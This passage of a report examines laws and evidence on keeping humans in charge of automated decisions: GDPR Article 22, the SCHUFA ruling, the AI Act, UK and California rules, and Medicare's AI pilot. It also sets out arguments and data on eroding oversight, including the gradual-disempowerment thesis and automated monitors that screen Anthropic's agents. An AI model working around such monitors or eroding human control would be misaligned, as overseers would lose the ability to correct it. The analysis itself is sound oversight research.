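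The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. This would rule out the drone that targets adults carrying rifles but could still allow missile interceptors, so it fits the arguments better than a ban on every irreversible decision. It would be difficult to enforce, because whether a drone waits for permission may depend on a few lines of code, which inspectors can't see from outside and its owner could change overnight.

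Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Countries took a similar route with anti-personnel mines. When talks under the same convention failed to ban the mines in 1996, Canada invited willing countries to write their own treaty, which they signed the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way might at first bind mainly the countries least likely to build them.

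## Where has the law drawn the line?

Countries that can't agree on a treaty about autonomous weapons have passed binding rules on automated decisions about loans, jobs and medical care. Some of these rules forbid a machine to decide alone or require a person to check its work. Others let it decide as long as people can object afterwards. A single adverb in a rule can determine whether a review by the official with 72 seconds for each file satisfies the law.

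### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

In 1978, France passed one of the earliest rules, which barred courts from basing a ruling about someone's behaviour on an automated profile of them. A version of it still applies, so a French judge probably couldn't base a bail decision on a risk score like COMPAS.

The European Union's main rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018 and is much broader. The text, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right covers only decisions that have legal effects, such as stopping someone's benefits, or that affect the person in a similarly significant way. The regulation itself gives the automatic refusal of an online loan application as an example,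 while a film recommendation presumably doesn't count.

Three exceptions allow software to decide: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able "to obtain human intervention", give their point of view and contest the decision, according to the copy of the text published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm. Software may therefore refuse a loan to a borrower who has consented, with a person becoming involved only if the borrower complains. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

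The word "solely" creates a further gap. If a bank clerk clicks "confirm" under every refusal, a person has taken part in each one. Europe's data-protection regulators said in 2018 guidelines that a company can't escape Article 22 with a token gesture like this. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The official with 400 files a day has the authority but can't consider the data, so under the guidelines her agency's decisions may well be solely automated. But a claimant would have trouble proving it, because he can't see how long she spent on his file.

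### When a score is the decision

A company can also split a decision so that nobody seems to have automated it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender turned down an applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete some of the data. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and it argued that the lenders made the decisions.

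That argument mattered because the GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ could have demanded an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, while SCHUFA, which did, would have had no duty to explain. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's description of this as a "lacuna in legal protection".

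In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract, according to the law firm Michalsons. The court relied on the German judges' finding, quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so a company can break it even if nobody invokes the right it grants. The case then went back to Germany, where the judges had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

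In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked past the bank's formal authority to see who had real authority. But it didn't define how strongly a bank must rely on a score, and the refusal rate alone can't show how much a bank does rely on one. If a bank turns down 97 of 100 applicants with poor scores, its clerks might have studied each applicant's income and debts and reached the same conclusion themselves. A better test would compare people with similar finances and different scores. If the bank lends to 90 of 100 such people when their scores are good and to three of 100 when their scores are poor, it is clearly relying mostly on the score.

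A later case made the right to an explanation more useful. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the check had actually used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough.

### Is Article 22 about to change?

Article 22 remains in force in the EU, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes, but the European Commission has proposed changing it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The dispute is about when software is "necessary" for a contract. Currently, a lender that could easily have clerks assess applications may struggle to show that it needs software to decide them. Under the proposal, the contract exception could apply even if a person could have made the decision.

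Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that automation could become lawful simply because a company had built its business around it. This is a fair criticism, since a lender could employ no clerks and then argue that it needs software because it has none. The Commission could reply that some online services are only affordable because staff don't handle each application, and that customers could still ask for a person afterwards.

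The EU's national governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position. Once it does, the two have to negotiate a final text.

### Oversight by design

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them, but it doesn't forbid automated decisions. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, deciding who gets public benefits, and helping judges apply the law.

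The article requires that an overseer be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and stop the system. The system must also help her stay aware of automation bias. For most systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need.

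Article 14 comes closer to decision ownership than "solely" does, but much of it concerns what the overseer is able to do rather than what she does. Software with clear explanations and a large override button might comply even if an agency gives its staff 72 seconds for each case. A court could hold that "necessary support" includes enough time, although the Act sets no minimum. A system that acts first and lets a supervisor step in can also comply, so human-on-the-loop oversight may be enough.

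No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

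### Britain reverses the rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Companies may now let software make significant decisions about people in most cases, but they must tell those people about the decisions and let them give their views, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. A restriction like the old one remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or ethnicity.

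For an online loan, the difference between British and EU law may be small. A German lender needs to fit one of the three exceptions and a British one doesn't, but both usually have to involve a person if the applicant asks. The difference is larger for an employer that wants software to reject most of its 5,000 applicants. Under EU law, the employer would have to argue that automation was necessary or get consent that applicants could freely refuse. In Britain, it could generally go ahead if it offered the safeguards.

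The British wording is better in one respect: it counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a clerk who just clicks "confirm" clearly doesn't change anything. The Act also lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful. But Parliament made this tighter definition matter less, because a company whose decisions are solely automated usually only has to provide the safeguards.

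### Doctors and dismissals in California

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but California has some of the country's strictest rules. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

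An insurer can therefore automate approvals but not refusals. This makes sense if wrongly refusing treatment is worse than wrongly paying for it, and it saves reviewers' time for the patients who could be refused treatment. The law also bars software from relying solely on data about groups, which partly addresses Susienka's complaint about being judged by a report on similar people.

The requirement to consider the individual patient is meant to prevent cursory refusals. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its system. A doctor who spends a second on a case hasn't considered the patient's medical history, so her licence and signature wouldn't satisfy SB 1120. Another Californian law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting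 AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. This reviewer has something close to a legal veto, because the employer may not use the system's output if she can't corroborate the decision or finds the output "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading".

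A manager's veto over the software may be weaker than it looks, because the law lets the manager corroborate a decision with the same data that the software used. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a worker because gaps between her scans suggest she is idle for 90 minutes a day. A manager opens the scanner log, finds the gaps and confirms the decision. If the worker was training new colleagues during those gaps, her supervisor could have told the manager, but the law doesn't require the manager to ask, though it allows it.

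An employer that relies primarily on software to dismiss a worker must tell her so in writing, state that a person reviewed the result, and give contact details for someone she can ask about it. She can also request a description of the data about her. But the law doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts lawsuits over the phrase. An employer who wants to avoid sending notices has a reason to claim that the software was only one factor.

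Enforcement is also limited. The penalty is $500 per violation, though a court can add punitive damages and legal costs. An earlier draft would have let workers sue for damages under the law themselves, but legislators removed that clause, so workers depend on the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor. One clause helps workers by requiring the employer to prove that it complied, once someone has shown that it used software. But that clause refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, and an employer could argue that this doesn't cover dismissals. "Deactivation" usually means closing a gig worker's account, and the word seems to be left over from a draft.

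Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 because he thought it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on harmless tools, according to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains. The new law would not protect Dana if software ranked her below Eli for a job, though state privacy regulations may cover some such decisions.

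### A name, a veto or an appeal

These rules differ mostly in when a person gets involved and what she has to be able to do.

| Rule | Key words | When a person gets involved | What she must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Before the decision, or on request under an exception | Consider the data and change the decision, on the regulators' reading |
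| EU, AI Act Article 14 | "disregard, override or reverse" | While the system is in use | Understand, override and stop the system |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | "no meaningful human involvement" | Usually afterwards, on request | Intervene in a contested decision |
| California, SB 1120 | "shall not deny, delay, or modify" | Before a refusal | Make the medical judgement herself |
| California, SB 947 | "shall not rely solely" | Before discipline or dismissal | Corroborate the output or block its use |

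Hardly any of these laws give the affected person the decision-maker's name. California's insurance law comes closest, requiring an insurer that refuses a treatment to include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible in its letter to the patient's doctor. By contrast, the contact person in an SB 947 notice can be someone in human resources who had no part in the dismissal. Naming the professional doesn't prove that they thought about the case, but it gives them a reason to read the file, because the patient's doctor may call to object.

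SB 1120 requires the most human authority because it assigns the judgement itself to a person. Under SB 947 and the AI Act, a person's role is to confirm or correct an answer the machine has already produced. People do this badly when they lack time or independent information, and neither law guarantees both. British law mostly offers an appeal, which helps people who know that something went wrong and have the energy to fight it.

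### Medicare's AI pilot

An American experiment called WISeR shows how hard it can be to tell who decides. Traditional Medicare, the government's health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating someone. Since January 2026 it has required it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. A doctor can treat the patient without requesting approval, but the same company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

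The companies get a share of the spending they prevent. If a company's share were 10%, refusing a $5,000 implant would earn it $500. Doctors have the opposite incentive, since traditional Medicare pays them for each procedure they perform. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, pays companies less if they do badly on quality measures. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS also withholds payment for a refusal if the patient wins an appeal.

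CMS says licensed clinicians make the final decision on every refusal. Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot. The stated arrangement resembles California's for insurers, but a clinician who receives only the requests that the software wouldn't approve knows its assessment before reviewing them.

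In *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over claims to the companies. The contractors who normally handle Medicare claims still formally approve or deny them, but they must follow the companies' determinations. The Court of Justice reasoned in much the same way about SCHUFA, although the contractors have even less freedom than the banks had. GAO found that authority had moved from one set of organisations to another, but it did not find that software made the decisions, and it noted the requirement for clinicians as a safeguard.

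Patients and doctors describe errors and delays in Medicare's trial of AI prior authorization. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that some called the trial "horrendous". HEALTH CARE un-covered relays a Seattle Times account of a man who waited more than two months for a treatment that let him walk without pain. According to Hanson, an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that procedures that had once taken about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records. Writing for the group, Cohen (2026) says in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients.

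Some official figures support the complaints about delay. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The limit for a first decision was three days. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved at the first attempt. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, a research letter in *JAMA* found that use of the targeted procedures fell by about 20% compared with other states. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the lost treatment had been wasteful.

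CMS's statement and the patients' accounts could both be true. A licensed clinician may sign every refusal while patients wait for weeks, because a delay doesn't require a signature. California's rule covers delays better because it forbids software to delay treatment as well as deny it, but it applies to insurers in California, not to traditional Medicare in six other states. None of these figures measures how often clinicians overruled the software or how long they spent on each case, so we can't tell from them whether the clinicians had real authority.

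Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to speak to another clinician, and patients can appeal if Medicare denies the claim. The experience of private Medicare plans suggests that few will appeal. KFF, a health research organisation, found that people appealed only 11.7% of the requests those plans refused in 2023, and that 81.7% of the appeals at least partly succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed fewer than one in ten refusals. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, but some of the others were probably wrongly refused too. If WISeR follows the same pattern, losing its fee on successful appeals will cost a company very little.

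GAO also concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, and CMS has said it may add more states and procedures.

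## Does the line hold as machines become more capable?

California's ban on automated refusals of medical treatment will stay the same however good the software becomes, unless legislators change it. Most limits on delegation are less secure because they are company policies, professional habits or program settings, which can change a lot without anyone deciding that they should.

### How a limit moves by itself

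Suppose a lender pays people to review its software's decisions. As before, *e* is the software's error rate and *c* is the share of its errors that a reviewer catches. Each review costs *r*, each error does harm worth *L*, and the lender bears a share *s* of that harm. Leaving aside correct decisions that the reviewer overrules by mistake, reviewing saves the lender money only if

*e* > *r*/(*csL*).

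Suppose a lender spends $5 to review each decision its software makes, and the review catches half of the errors. A wrong decision costs the lender $200 and the applicant $800. The lender gains from reviewing if the software gets more than 5% of cases wrong, but if the applicant's losses count too, reviewing is worthwhile down to 1%. So if better software cuts the error rate from 8% to 3%, the lender has a reason to stop reviewing, although each $5 review would still prevent $15 of harm on average. Below 1%, stopping would make sense even counting the applicant's losses, so moving a limit isn't always bad.

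Reviewers also get worse without practice. If they catch only a quarter of the errors, the lender's threshold doubles to 10%, and reviewing would have cost more than it saved even with the old software. The lender then has a reason to review less, which gives reviewers even less practice.

Competition adds to the pressure, because a rival that drops reviews saves $5 a loan and can answer in seconds. At Anthropic, Claude spends around 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Without the waiting, the same work would take a fifth of the time. People are simply away for some of those pauses, but they use others to work out what they want.

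Small increases in a machine's authority can also add up to a large one. A shop might let software approve refunds of up to $50, find no problems, and double the limit. After six doublings, the limit is $3,200. Each increase looked safe because of the record so far, but the shop can learn little about the fraud that a $3,200 limit attracts from a good record on $50 refunds.

### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson describes a related pressure in "The Turing Trap" (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes by imitating a person. Brynjolfsson thinks engineers, executives and governments are too keen on machines that copy what people already do. He contrasts these with machines that augment people by letting them do new things and making their labour more valuable. His distinction is economic and doesn't depend on who makes the decisions.

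In "The Turing Trap", Erik Brynjolfsson imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece, such as herding sheep and making pottery. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of the gains since then have come from doing things nobody could do before.

Workers whom a company needs can bargain for a share of what it earns. The trap is that if machines replace them, they lose that bargaining power and, with it, much of their ability to change the arrangement. Brynjolfsson adds that the American tax system encourages replacement, because a business that makes a billion dollars with a thousand employees generates payroll and income taxes that a business with no employees doesn't.

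Taxing labor and capital more equally would weaken one reason to replace people with machines. It wouldn't by itself keep people making the decisions, since a well-paid employee can spend her day approving whatever the software proposes.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry from jobs to whole societies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

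1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them in line partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. AI may also be better at pursuing goals that already reward harm to people.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
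6. People could end up permanently unable to affect what happens to them.

People could lose control over decisions without any AI rebelling. Companies that keep strict human oversight may lose to competitors that don't, and AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. People also stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Students who expect software to read scans in ten years may not train as radiologists, and the resulting shortage then becomes a reason to use the software.

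The second premise is the most original part of the argument. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and reasonably willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government living on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Oil states are a rough comparison, since several fund themselves without taxing their people much and allow them little say. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is. This suggests that good institutions can outlast the need for people's labour, at least for some decades and while other countries still depend on it.

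*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That assumption needs defending, because if people lost their incomes, many AI companies would lose customers, and voters might turn against the technology while their votes still counted.

Law can also remove the competitive disadvantage. A Californian insurer that pays doctors to review refusals isn't undercut by local rivals, because they have to do the same. This works when one government has authority over all the competitors, but much less well between armies, as the talks in Geneva showed. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process as a whole. I find their argument convincing about the direction of the pressure, but much less convincing as a forecast of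 the outcome.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from building useful products, which is slower, and getting organisations to change, which is slower still. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt.

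Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without approving every output. Engineers can restrict what a system has access to, monitor it, audit it and build in automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI, and they think badly controlled AI will usually make too many mistakes to make business sense.

Robotaxis fit this view. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year, while its more cautious rival Waymo kept expanding. But this injury happened on a public street and regulators could take the cars off the road, whereas it is much harder to see when a lender wrongly refuses applicants.

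Adoption has been quick in some kinds of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. This isn't a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because programmers can test code and undo changes. Adoption across the whole economy is closer to what they expected. According to Fortune, Anthropic economist Peter McCrory says there is no occupation in the US Labor Department's database for which Claude handles every task.

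Slow adoption doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, however, because they predict a gradual process. The two sides mainly disagree about whether institutions will use the time to build better controls or get used to having fewer controls.

### Counting augmentation and automation

Figures on how people use AI could help settle this question. The best-known series is the Anthropic Economic Index, in which a model sorts conversations with Claude into five types (Anthropic, 2026). Two types count as automation. In a directive conversation, someone hands over a task, such as translating a document, with little further input. In a feedback loop, the person gives Claude a task and then reports what still needs fixing. In the other three types, which count as augmentation, people work on something with Claude over several rounds, ask it to check their own work, or use it to learn.

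In August 2025, more conversations in Claude's chat product were classed as automation than as augmentation. By November, 52% were classed as augmentation and 45% as automation, according to Anthropic's January 2026 report. PPC Land reports that augmentation reached 53% in February. Based on these figures, people don't seem to be steadily delegating more to Claude.

But the labels don't measure delegation in this report's sense. Translating a menu counts as automation, although it involves no important decision. Someone might ask Claude to explain two pension plans and then pick the one it favours without thinking further. That conversation may be classified as "learning", which counts as augmentation, because the classifier has no data on what she does afterwards.

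The chat figures also leave out coding work that has been shifting to Anthropic's programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Automation is more common there, so the share of augmentation in chat could hold steady while people delegate more overall.

Anthropic's report of June 2026 rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, averaged 0.37 points higher than chats and sessions in Cowork, its agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people handing over the same kinds of task more completely in Claude Code. A typical chat or Cowork session that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. People who prefer to delegate may choose Claude Code,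 but the product itself probably encourages delegation too.

### How long agents work alone

Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each prompt led to about ten actions by Claude. Users with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each prompt and succeeded more often.

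That looks like the division of labour Licklider wanted, with people setting the goals. But counting decisions gives each one equal weight. A user may choose every feature of a medical booking site and leave Claude to decide how to store the patients' records, which could be the most important decision. The study also excluded agents that run without a user present, which do a substantial share of the work.

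*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic study, looked at how long Claude Code works before it stops. The typical stretch was about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in the three months to January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and people had gone back to work after the holidays, so the drop may reflect who was using the agent more than how much they trusted it.

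New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from being in the loop, approving each action, to being on the loop, monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That may explain the difference, since someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. But the interruption rate, like an override rate, can't show whether users stepped in at the right moments.

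Agents could probably work alone for longer than people let them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put this at about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) gave a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warned that it can't reliably measure anything longer with its tasks. The figure describes how hard a task is, not how long the model runs, and real work is often messier than a test. Because the model fails half the time on tasks of this length, someone has to check the result, which could take hours for a task that would have taken a person two working days.

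People at Anthropic already can't read everything their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read all their agents' output.

Anthropic has machines do most of the checking. Its research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, a second system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to people. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call this control, but that control depends on the monitors, because people see only a tiny fraction of what the agents do.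 Planting errors would be one way to test the monitors, as it is for human reviewers.

Almost all these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agents. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that Anthropic has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary, to attract users and investors. The company also has an interest in showing that people remain in charge. Its own models did much of the classifying, as in its study of disempowerment.

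### Six conditions for augmentation

Wu and colleagues think that changes to a whole process of work over time matter most, and that usage figures miss them. Their September 2026 framework therefore includes long-term effects among its six conditions for augmentation.

| Condition | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Durable net value | The gain is larger than the cost of checking, repairs and extra strain on staff | The saved work turns up somewhere else |
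| Meaningful human control | Staff have the skill, time, information and authority to overrule the AI, and can carry on without it | Approval becomes a ceremony |
| Clear accountability and recovery | Particular people have authority over decisions, and there is a plan for failures | Nobody is responsible for an error |
| Deepening learning | Staff keep gaining expertise and judgement | They come to depend on the AI |
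| Career pathways | Entry-level jobs and promotions survive | Junior roles disappear |
| Job purpose | The work motivates people and gives them some say | The AI gets the interesting tasks |

An organisation can check the first three when it introduces a system and at regular reviews. The other three take years to assess, and they affect whether the second one lasts. The easiest tasks to delegate are routine ones with easily checked results, and these often teach junior staff to recognise mistakes. A company could therefore follow the same review procedure for ten years and end up with reviewers who can't recognise mistakes.

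Anthropic's own hiring shows how this might begin. Junior people made up 27% of its new technical staff in early 2025 and 9% by mid-2026, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. The company was still growing, tripling in size in a year, and the researchers warn that other employers can't copy many of its practices. But Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also found reduced hiring but few layoffs.

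One of those companies, a law firm, found that junior lawyers were learning less because AI now wrote some of the first drafts. It had junior and senior lawyers edit the AI's drafts together, according to the Japanese-language site Head Topics. Wu and colleagues would go further. In their example of a social survey with an AI interviewer, they want researchers to first design the questions and classify some of the answers themselves, because people who start with the machine's version tend to stay close to it.

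The framework came out of a workshop, and nobody has yet shown that workplaces meeting its conditions do better. Meeting them also costs money, and a firm that trains juniors may lose them to a rival that doesn't. Still, the conditions direct attention to the right things. Singapore's labour ministry found that 70.7% of firms using AI reported higher productivity, but Wu and colleagues point out that the ministry's statistics don't capture the full cost of checking and repairs.

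### Taking decisions back

Organisations sometimes take back decisions they have delegated to machines. In August 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a formula to set A-level grades, based partly on each school's past results. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than teachers had recommended. Students protested, and within four days the government switched to the teachers' grades. But the switch inflated grades, raising the share of A and A* grades from about 28% to 38%, far above the previous year's level.

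Australia took much longer. From 2016, the Robodebt scheme sent people demands to repay benefits, largely without the checks that staff had previously made. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while she was claiming benefits. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Complaints began almost at once, but the government stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when it conceded a court case. It later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

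Poland stopped using software to sort unemployed people in 2019, after its constitutional court found fault with the legal basis for the practice. Staff had almost never overridden the software, and they had not forced a change.

Some businesses have pulled back from automation because quality fell or they lost money. In 2024 the payments company Klarna said its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting agents so that customers could always reach a person. The chatbot still handled most conversations. The property company Zillow stopped buying homes in 2021 after relying heavily on an algorithm to price them and overpaying for thousands.

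These cases support Narayanan and Kapoor up to a point, because courts, customers and losses did force organisations to change. But the pressure came mostly from outside, and only after the harm. Having an alternative to go back to also helped. The English government could act in four days because teachers had already submitted their own grades. A hospital that had stopped training radiologists would need years to go back to relying on them.
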